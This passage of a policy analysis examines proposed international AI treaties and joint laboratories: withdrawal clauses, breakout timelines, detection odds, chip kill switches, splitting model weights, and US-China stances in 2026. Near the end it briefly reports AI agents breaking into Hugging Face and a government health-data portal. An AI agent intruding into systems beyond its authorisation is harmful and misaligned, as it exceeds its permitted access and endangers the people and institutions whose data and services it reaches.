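| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
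| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by 5 | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | None needed |

The "extraordinary events" clause has much the same wording in each of the four treaties that use it. A party may leave if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It normally has to explain those events, but no court or council has to agree with its decision.

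The United States used the clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of future attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and the treaty lapsed six months later. Members of Congress sued because he had not asked for their consent, but a federal court dismissed the case. Builders broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the exit. The notice period had delayed the forbidden work but allowed the government to prepare for it. Russia responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had not yet taken effect.

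North Korea's exit from the NPT gave other states less warning. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed only one day remained. Many states, including the United States, do not accept that it left lawfully. It tested a bomb in October 2006. It had frozen its plutonium programme in 1994 without dismantling it, and some 8,000 spent fuel rods remained in storage under international seals. Once it had expelled the inspectors, it could restart its reactor and extract plutonium from the rods. A state that joins an AI monopoly and keeps its data centres would be in a similar position.

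### Withdrawal from an AI agreement

Article XV of the draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It includes the "extraordinary events" clause and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During those months, the departing state must help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Under the agency's supervision, it must hand over or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, the other parties may still sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or attack its data centres if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

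A state that left the treaty would therefore still be bound by the prohibition. The coalition might be able to enforce this against a country that imports its chips. To withdraw lawfully, the United States would have to give up the computers on which its companies run ordinary services, and a president worried enough to leave would be unlikely to agree to that. He would more likely leave in breach of Article XV, and the remaining parties would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. The condition would therefore most constrain the states least able to build superintelligence.

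Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no withdrawal article, although members of the real INTELSAT could leave on three months' notice. Forethought describes the treaty as an interim arrangement that members would replace by 2045 or five years after the development of AGI, whichever comes first. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a member wanting to leave earlier would have to argue that the founders had meant to allow it. This rule may not stop members from leaving. The United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause either, but Indonesia stopped taking part in 1965 and returned the following year.

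### Four months' notice

Finke recommends letting states leave an AI agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The quickest construction of any frontier data centre so far took about four months, and companies plan to build the fastest gigawatt-scale one in 12. A member that gave notice on the first day of construction would therefore be free to train by the time the outsider's building was ready. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so most of them require longer notice.

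By this reasoning, four months is an upper limit, chosen to protect members from outsiders. The limit allows some slack because the outsider must still train a model after finishing the building. But the members lose that slack if the building is already half complete when they discover it, and Finke notes that construction may get faster.

The calculation omits what the remaining members need when one leaves. If they still have frontier programmes, they can respond at once. Under a monopoly they would have to reconnect their chips, reassemble their teams and run trials before they could train anything large, which might well take more than four months. They would also need to give notice, unless the first departure freed everyone, as under the Washington Naval Treaty, where one country's notice ended the treaty for all parties two years later.

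A monopoly treaty could reconcile the two needs by normally requiring a year's notice of withdrawal, but allowing a shorter period if an inspectorate confirmed a threat from outside. If the departing state alone judged the threat, it could abuse the shorter period.

Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But the naval treaty did have an exit clause, which Japan used in December 1934. The clause did not allow an early exit, so the treaty is better evidence for a fixed minimum term.

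A member might also want to leave because it found that another member was cheating, or that the joint laboratory had fallen under one government's control. The Vienna Convention's other routes out of a treaty would not help much. Finke suggests that a non-member's sudden progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, but negotiators who had read his paper would have foreseen such progress, and Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee.

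His argument about sovereignty also weakens the case for leaving out an exit clause. He expects a state to be more likely to violate an agreement that gives it too little freedom, especially if the other members cannot switch off its computers. An exit clause with a long notice period probably makes a monopoly safer, because a member that leaves openly gives the others months of warning that they would not get if it cheated.

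### How long a breakout takes

A state that decides to break out needs chips and electricity, people who know how to use them, trial runs to find out what works, and a main training run. To match the joint laboratory, it must also make the progress the laboratory has made since the ban began. Some of these steps can overlap. The other states' time to respond is whatever remains of the breakout when they notice it.

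Suppose a member closed its frontier programmes two years ago but kept 230,000 H100s, about as many as China's known clusters had in October 2025, for running existing models. Its leaders now want a model as good as the joint laboratory's best, which took 10^27 FLOP to train. Reconnecting the chips and gathering a team might take three months, and trial runs two more, though both figures are guesses. At the chip speed assumed in earlier sections, the full training run would then take about four months, for a total of nine.

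That total assumes the team knows the laboratory's current methods. If methods improved threefold each year inside the laboratory and not at all outside it, a team with two-year-old methods would need nine times as much compute, and its main run would take more than three years. Returning researchers could therefore matter more to a breakout than idle data centres. The Oxford Martin School's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries could "call home" leading researchers for a partnership, and a government planning a breakout could make the same appeal. If the state had stolen the weights, it would need no training run.

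Under a coexistence design, a member of the joint laboratory already has its own chips, teams and training runs at work. If the agreement sets no limit on national programmes, the member has nothing to break out of, and leaving deprives the others only of its contributions. If the agreement sets a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the member could continue a run to 3×10^27, which would take about eight more months. The resulting model would be roughly as good as one that everyone could lawfully train after a year of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate.

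| Months needed | Monopoly, old methods | Monopoly, laboratory's methods | Monopoly, stolen weights | Coexistence under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and staff | 3 | 3 | Less than 1 | 0 |
| Trial runs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Main run, or excess over the cap | 37 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 42 | 9 | Less than 1 | 8 |
| Left if others notice when the forbidden run starts | 37 | 4 | None | 8 |

The last row matters most because it shows how quickly the other members could respond. Under the cap, a violator would face rivals with working programmes, and the known American clusters of October 2025 could have matched its 3×10^27 run in under three months. Under the monopoly, the other members would need five months to reach the point where the violator already was. They would have to rely on the joint laboratory staying ahead, or on sanctions and sabotage.

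A state without suitable data centres would take longer, about ten to eighteen months based on Finke's construction times of four to twelve months, even with the laboratory's methods. Scher and colleagues accept that existing chips may make breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and because a harsher agreement would be harder to negotiate. They rely on strong verification and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

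Hidden chips could also shorten the time. In Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China slow AI development together so that nobody builds superintelligence before 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these chips to licensed sites open to each other's auditors. If the world had ten million H100s, the untraced 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over six months. Many of them would presumably belong to scattered owners, but a government that had hidden its own chips in advance could use them together.

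### The shrinking window

Breakout time can also shorten while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop capability research while a follower is six months behind a leader. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it learns mostly from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

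An inspection system that finds a violation within ten months is therefore fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. Members that want the same protection over time must tighten inspections or limit the growth in chips. The window is even shorter when the two sides are nearly equal. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months.

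Gan also calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Let C be a country's payoff from keeping the agreement, T its payoff from a secret breakout that nobody answers in time, and R its payoff if the others catch the breakout in time and an open race resumes. If they catch it in time with probability p, the expected payoff from cheating is pR + (1 − p)T. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). In his example, C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and R is 1, so the others need at least about a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time.

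His model has no joint laboratory, but the formula shows why a monopoly increases the reward for cheating. A country that successfully breaks a monopoly has the only frontier programme outside the joint laboratory, while one that breaks a cap is only a little ahead of several rivals. The others would need a 50% chance of catching the cheat if the monopoly raised T to 4, but about 6% if a modest cap lowered it to 2.6.

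Better monitoring costs more, and each country in the model will pay only up to what it gains from cooperation. In the baseline, the agreement therefore holds only while a cheat needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which stops being true about 19 months into the pause. Raising T to 4 increases this minimum to about 12.5 months, longer than the follower needs even on the first day, so the agreement never starts. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum would be about 6.2 months, and the agreement could run for a while. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured what governments would pay to win or avoid such a contest.

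Deterring a rational government also takes a lower chance of detection than preventing a breakout does. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. An agreement meant to prevent an irreversible disaster would need a much higher chance of detection.

The threat to restart can fail. When Gan's model puts the chance of catastrophe from a race at 80%, as in his main scenario, a leader who discovers a breakout does better to keep waiting than to join the race. The follower can work this out, so monitoring does not deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. This is a problem for a monopoly, because people who think a race would probably be fatal have the strongest reason to want a monopoly and the least reason to respond to a violation by racing.

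A joint laboratory that keeps working has some protection against being overtaken that a halt lacks. In Gan's model, a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could by its own research is never overtaken. The follower in his scenario is weak enough that the leader could do this with less than 1% of its computing power. The laboratory's supporters most want it to be able to stop completely to solve a safety problem, but it would lose this protection if it did. The protection also helps little if a defector needs only a dangerous system, not the best one.

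### If the host seizes the laboratory

A host government can skip most of these steps by seizing the laboratory's computers and models. If the weights were usable, the other members would have less warning than the year or so that the planners of 1946 had counted on.

MAGIC's preferred single site is the most exposed to seizure. A neutral host such as Singapore might be less interested than a great power in dominating others with the technology. But a small host would also be less able to stop a great power from seizing the laboratory, and the other members would have no second site from which to respond.

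Under a coexistence design, a host country would gain little by seizing a laboratory that trails the companies, because it could buy or download most of what the laboratory has. A joint testing institute would be a better target, even though it builds no models. If several companies had given the institute the weights of their newest models for inspection, the host could seize them all at once.

To guard against an American seizure, Forethought proposes that the other founders host half of the project's computing power, that the kill switches be shared, and that the weights be split. The draft treaty in its appendix includes the division of sites but not the shared kill switches or the split weights.

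Dividing the sites among members protects best against seizure by the smaller ones. If the eight founders other than the United States shared their half of the computing power equally, each would host about 6% of the total and would gain little by seizing its site. The United States could seize the other half, and it could also requisition computers from its own companies. If it had the model weights, it would hardly need the foreign sites.

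### Kill switches

The simplest kill switch is a remote command that shuts down the chips. A host could defeat it by cutting the data centre's outside connections before the command arrived. A safer design would let each chip work only while it held a permit that the founders renewed, for example, every day. If the host seized the building, the founders would stop renewing the permits, and the chips would stop working soon afterwards.

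Such permits need chips that enforce them even when a government holds the chips in its own workshop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a processor that checks the rules and a secure enclosure that protects it. Tampering with the enclosure would permanently disable the chip before the attacker could extract its secret keys. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. The founders would probably have to order such chips years before the laboratory opened, and would still need a way to manage the many chips without these features.

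They would also have to trust whoever designed the chips. Most advanced AI chips come from American companies, and a hidden way around the permits would defeat a device meant to restrain Washington. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers ways to build trust, including checks on existing designs, a new design that governments develop together, and redundant designs from rival parties. Redundant designs seem the most convincing option for governments that distrust each other, though they would make every machine more expensive.

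The founders would have to settle who could use the switch. Forethought wants leaders of all founding members to have access, which could mean either that any one of them may stop the project or that they must all agree. If one leader were enough, New Zealand could halt the project during a trade dispute, and so could a hacker with one leader's stolen credentials. If all had to agree, the American president could block a shutdown aimed at the United States. Letting any four of the eight founders other than the United States stop the chips would avoid both problems.

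Even a perfect switch would stop only the laboratory's own chips. A host that had quietly copied usable weights to another data centre could keep running the model there after the founders switched off the original one. Plan A uses a more violent threat, which Zvi summarises as "mutually assured compute destruction" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Sabotage or attack would not require special chips and could reach machines outside the laboratory, but it could start a war. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that members cannot halt each other's work and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

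### Splitting the weights

The founders could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that any six of the nine could rebuild it. Adi Shamir published a method for doing this in 1979. The key is the point where a polynomial curve of degree five crosses the vertical axis, and each founder gets one other point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, but five points fit a curve through every possible key, so five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key. A thief who copied only the encrypted file would be unable to use the weights.

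The method protects stored weights well and relies on old, dependable mathematics. It is weaker when the model runs, because ordinary chips need the weights in readable form. Once six founders had approved the use of a model at an American site, the weights would be inside computers that American soldiers could reach. Hardware guarantees like those described above could keep them encrypted except inside approved chips. The protection would then depend on the enclosure again, and the host could take its time attacking it on as many chips as it held.

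The founders would also have to protect the model during training, because it exists in readable form from the first day. They could split the running model among countries, with each site holding some of its layers and passing results to the next, so that no host would have the whole model. The delays between sites would slow users' answers somewhat and make training much less efficient, and the failure of one site would stop the system.

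The two-thirds rule also exposes the United States to the risk that its allies take the model. Six of the eight other founders could rebuild the key without American consent, and the same countries would hold up to half of the project's chips. Forethought designed the rule to prevent an American takeover, but the US government would probably notice this risk too. It might demand that every reconstruction of the key include its own share, which would let it veto use of the model but not decrypt the weights alone.

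### What a departing member takes with it

An ordinary departure would bring smaller versions of the same problems. The departing state would have one share of the key, citizens who had worked on the laboratory's models, and perhaps a data centre containing its chips. The remaining members could issue new shares and destroy the old ones, but six old shares could still decrypt any old copy of the weights. The members could recover the chips only if the departing government let them. The founders would therefore do better to agree on a buyout when they join, and to use chips that stop working without permits from the other members.

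They could not recover what the researchers knew. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would not bind a government that had left and wanted its citizens to work, and compartmentalization would help only if each person really knew just a small part of the method. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much secrecy delays a follower. Halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. He does not estimate the cost of either measure. In a joint laboratory, secrecy would require keeping members' own scientists from learning how the models work, although many governments would have joined partly to gain that knowledge.

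## Whether the United States and China would join either design

Voting rules, inspections and exit clauses matter only if the leading AI states agree to build a joint laboratory. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI, to tell each other about serious AI incidents, and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither government appears to have proposed a joint laboratory, and the published results of their talks do not refer to one.

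### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two countries held their first formal AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks lets negotiators offer concessions on issues such as tariffs or chips, but a trade dispute could also halt the AI talks.

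Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They differ mainly in vocabulary, because Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident.

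In mid-November the channel was still not working, and the governments relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for passing the reports on. A monopoly's inspectors would need much more information than this from the same companies, as well as access to their data centres.

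Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but neither he nor his officials have said what these would be. Xi's public position was more general, that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

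*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said on 21 November that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the officials met that day. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent similarly expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Exchanging testing methods is the agenda item closest to the work of a joint testing institute, though governments can compare methods without sharing a building or a model.

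Some specialists doubt that the talks can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

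### What Washington has refused

The American government wants to talk to China about AI but opposes international institutions with power over it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the September dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump has said he wants "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if they destroy trillions of dollars of value, and that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), a repost of an Epoch Times story. Bessent says American laboratories must stay at the frontier because they are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the administration believes this, it would see closing those laboratories as disarming.

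The United States has also hesitated over much smaller commitments to its allies. France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States would not join the other six countries in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe. An unnamed White House official called the proposal vague and feared needless bureaucracy. France planned to try again in December. The proposed group would not have closed any laboratories or held model weights, so the American response makes American support for a joint testing institute, as well as for a monopoly, seem less likely.

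Another of Trump's remarks conflicts with Forethought's plan. On 20 November he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Forethought wants the other founders to host half of the project's computing power. Allies could build the sites themselves, but they would still need American chips.

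At home the administration relies on companies to check themselves. Six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and in early December they accepted deadlines. Each must hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum control standards, and an independent committee of its board must have met to review compliance, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Auditors who learn to check a company's largest projects could be useful to a later treaty, although these will work for the companies. The Super Intelligence Force, the government body that coordinates AI policy, is charged with keeping America in the lead, and Trump maintains that nobody can put a brake on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

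### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials express more support for international institutions than US officials do. In September Guo Jiakun, a foreign-ministry spokesman, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, to coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards and to help poorer countries use AI.

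The Shanghai-based organisation that Beijing supports would give China a leading role without requiring it to close or share anything, so that support is weak evidence that China would accept a monopoly. The organisation could more easily accommodate a coexisting laboratory that gave developing countries computing power and training. The United States would probably not join a body based in Shanghai, which would leave China as the dominant member, as the United States was in INTELSAT.

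Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to China's security ministry, hold that cooperation on AI need not involve sharing model parameters or core technology. This position is compatible with an incident channel, common tests or joint research on small models, but not with a monopoly laboratory, whose staff could not do their work without sharing both. Withholding them would also limit what a joint testing institute could learn.

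In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese experts proposed inspections modeled on nuclear inspections. Nuclear inspections leave facilities with their owners, so this approach suits a cap or plain coexistence better than a monopoly. It could still help with either design, because inspectors trained to measure lawful training runs could later look for unlawful ones. The experts cannot commit their governments, but they may have shown officials on each side which kinds of inspection the other could tolerate.

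An editorial in China's Global Times, *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase*, also argues for pooling resources, though for commercial data centres. It suggests combining American research and software with Chinese electricity, engineers and construction. It cites estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre takes about 12 months to build in China, while American projects generally take more than three years. Construction costs $5.5 to 6.5 million per megawatt in China and $8 to 12 million in the United States.

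On these figures, building a 100-megawatt site in China would save between $150 million and $650 million. The chips would cost far more. If half the electricity went to them, the site could hold about 70,000 H100s, worth roughly $2.2 billion at 2025 prices. The two years saved would matter more than the money to a laboratory trying to keep up with the frontier. But American chip controls and Trump's opposition to data centres abroad rule out building there for now, and few American officials would want a joint laboratory's computers in China.

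### What the laboratories' leaders want

Some of the people who run AI companies are more willing to cooperate than their governments. Hassabis hopes that developers will take the last steps to AGI in an international effort like CERN, and he returned to the idea at Davos in January 2026. His conditional support for a pause commits him to little until the other companies agree, and no American or British executive can get Chinese companies to do so.

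In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and eventually cooperation between countries. He wants to slow down while keeping the American lead, which is an unattractive offer for China. If China is seven months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed, China will need fourteen months to reach the American laboratories' current level. A slowdown that keeps the capability gap constant increases the number of months China is behind, so China would probably ask for something in return.

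Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November that questioned whether people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He called on researchers to leave the "default path" and develop technology that gives people more autonomy. All three men work for companies with large frontier programmes, which a monopoly would close. Their public support would make a treaty easier for an American president to defend, but their companies' shareholders might disagree with them.

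### Inducements and threats

The proposals offer states a share of the costs, access to talent, chips, votes and trade. They also threaten to exclude states that refuse.

Sharing costs appeals mostly to countries that cannot pay alone. A partner that paid half of the most expensive training run that the Oxford Martin School projects for 2028 would save an American company $3.3 billion. That is less than half of one per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. If runs reached the trillion dollars that Forethought expects, the case for sharing costs would be much stronger, and even the richest companies might welcome a government's money.

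Pooling talent could work against the United States. Its companies already employ many of the foreign researchers whom a joint laboratory would recruit, and a neutral site might draw some of them away. China would gain if its scientists could work beside these researchers, and American security officials would object for that reason.

Chips are the strongest inducement in the monopoly proposals, but China has reason to discount them. The best Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under American licences is the H200, and Bessent says they are ordering few of them because China is trying to build its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has said that if the United States sells China no chips, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, however, and if so, guaranteed access to the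 best chips would still be valuable to China. But Beijing would have to trust the guarantee, and the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Forethought's threat to cut off all AI-related trade is larger, and it might eventually cover most manufactured goods, since factories and products increasingly use AI. Cutting off this trade with China would hurt the countries that made the threat, and some of them might refuse to do it.

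The United States is already building a coalition that could control supply. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, began in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. When Pax Silica launched, the State Department said it did not mean to isolate any country, though Washington has reportedly pressed some governments to choose a side. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign-ministry spokeswoman, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

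Four of the nine Pax Silica partners, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, are also among the eight countries that Forethought wants as founders of Intelsat for AGI. The other four, Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands, did not sign the Pax Silica declaration. The Dutch absence matters most, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A coalition monopoly could perhaps grow out of Pax Silica, but its members have agreed only to protect supplies and infrastructure, and none has promised to limit its own AI development.

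### Would Washington want a monopoly it controls?

Forethought argues that the United States would accept an international monopoly if it had most of the control, as it did at INTELSAT. The precedent is fair but limited. The United States needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies for satellites, and it now needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Asian chip factories for AI. But it already gets much of that cooperation through export controls and Pax Silica, and allies have not asked for votes, profits or kill switches in exchange.

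An American government that expects to win alone would therefore see little reason to give up 48% of a project it could own outright. It might change its mind if it began to fear a disaster, if training runs became too expensive, or if its allies threatened to withhold supplies. Forethought expects some such pressure from allies, but those that signed the November declaration were drawing closer to the United States, and none had publicly threatened to withhold supplies.

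China would be in a harder position still, because it could not block a major decision on its own. As an ordinary member, it could buy some of the 23% of shares that Forethought sets aside for later investors. Even if it bought all of them, it would hold about 24%, including its share as a country in good standing. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes, so China would need nearly ten more percentage points from American allies or the rest of the world. It would have no say under the separate rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree.

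Votes are not the only thing China could gain, since a monopoly might also save it from a dangerous race. A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose China values living in a world that the United States leads at 1, winning the race itself at w, and a disaster at 0. If it joins, it gets 1 unless a disaster happens anyway, which has probability m. If it races, it wins with probability p and otherwise lives with American leadership, but the race ends in disaster with probability r. Joining is better when

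1 − m > (1 − r)(1 − p + pw).

The table sets m at 10% and gives the highest value of w at which China would still prefer to join.

| China's chance of winning a race | Race has a 20% risk of disaster | Race has a 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 3 |

If Chinese leaders put the risk of a race at 50% and their chance of winning at 20%, they would join if winning was worth less than five times as much to them as living with American leadership. At a 20% risk, the limit would fall to 1.6 times. If they thought a race was no riskier than the monopoly, they would never join, since they would prefer winning to losing. These numbers are only illustrations, but a 1% share of the profits hardly changes them, which suggests that Beijing's answer depends more on how dangerous it thinks the race is than on the shares it is offered.

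Credible promises could change them more. Forethought's project would promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, which might make joining better for China than losing a race. If joining were worth 1.5 instead of 1, the 1.6 in the table would rise to 4.4. But China could reasonably doubt those promises if a body with an American majority enforced them.

A larger American lead would also affect the two governments in opposite ways. It would make joining more attractive to Beijing by lowering China's chance of winning, but it would make Washington more confident that it could win without a treaty. Chan thinks Trump feels free to approve the present talks because Trump believes the United States is ahead. That confidence may be enough for Washington to accept an incident channel, but probably not a treaty that requires the United States to give anything up. Greater fear of a disaster is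 the only change in this calculation that would push both governments towards joining.

### Which design has the better chance

Plain coexistence requires the least from the United States and China, because other states can open a joint laboratory without them. The European Future AI Initiative did not need American or Chinese consent. A joint testing institute with access to the leading companies' models would need more cooperation from them, and the United States has so far declined even a working group on the subject.

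The table compares what each design would offer the two governments and gives the most similar action they or others had taken by early December 2026.

| Design | Offer to the United States | Offer to China | Nearest step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence, laboratory of other states | Chip orders | Possibly another supplier of models | European Future AI Initiative |
| Coexistence, joint testing | Early warning of dangers | Early warning and a say in the tests | Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods |
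| Cap with inspections | Some check on Chinese projects | Some check on American projects | Experts' proposal of September |
| Intelsat for AGI | 52% of the votes, larger training runs | About 1% of the equity, promises about sovereignty | Pax Silica, for supply chains only |
| MAGIC | A share of the benefits, no fixed vote | A share of the benefits, no fixed vote | None |
| Halt by Scher and colleagues | A veto, at the cost of its lead | An equal veto | None |

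Intelsat for AGI offers the United States the most. The halt offers China the most politically, because it gives China an equal veto. No design offers both governments as much as each thinks it can get by continuing its own AI development. The halt comes closest if both believe that continuing would probably end in disaster, but they would also care least about votes in that case.

A cap with inspections seems the most plausible arrangement that would bind both countries. Their companies could keep working, neither country would have to share model weights, and the cap would be compatible with the Chinese think tank's condition about core technology. Inspectors could also check a high limit with existing methods. But a cap high enough for both governments to accept would probably change little at first, and it might not involve a joint laboratory.

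### Events that could change the answer

A serious accident is the event most likely to frighten both governments at once. In 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An accident that shut down a hospital or power grid in either country would make that question urgent. The governments would probably respond first by strengthening the incident channel. An accident would strengthen the case for a joint laboratory only if officials concluded that no national laboratory could contain the next system, and even the bombing of Hiroshima did not persuade governments to share control of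 atomic energy in 1946.

Cost could also push Washington to join. If a single training run cost hundreds of billions of dollars, investors might refuse to pay, and companies would turn to their government for help. Domestic opposition to data centres would add to the pressure. Voters in both parties showed signs of this opposition in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to an account of Trump's press conference published by KJZZ.

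China's progress in making chips would weaken any coalition's ability to enforce a monopoly. Once Chinese factories can make enough advanced chips, a threat to cut off supplies would lose most of its effect, and a treaty would have to offer China something it could not make for itself. The coalition therefore has the most leverage now, but the United States is also least interested now in using it to enforce a monopoly.

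American politics may change sooner than Chinese politics. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called on her colleagues to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban passed by Congress would give China a reason to negotiate, because the United States would already have made the concession that a monopoly would require of it. The ban could also tempt China to catch up while American companies paused development.

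Some smaller tests come in December. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, and France hopes to revive its G7 proposal that month. Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A written definition of an incident, or a published text on the joint guardrails, would be more progress than the two presidents made in Shenzhen. The United States will host the summit and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any agreement there is more likely to be between the two countries than among all G20 members.
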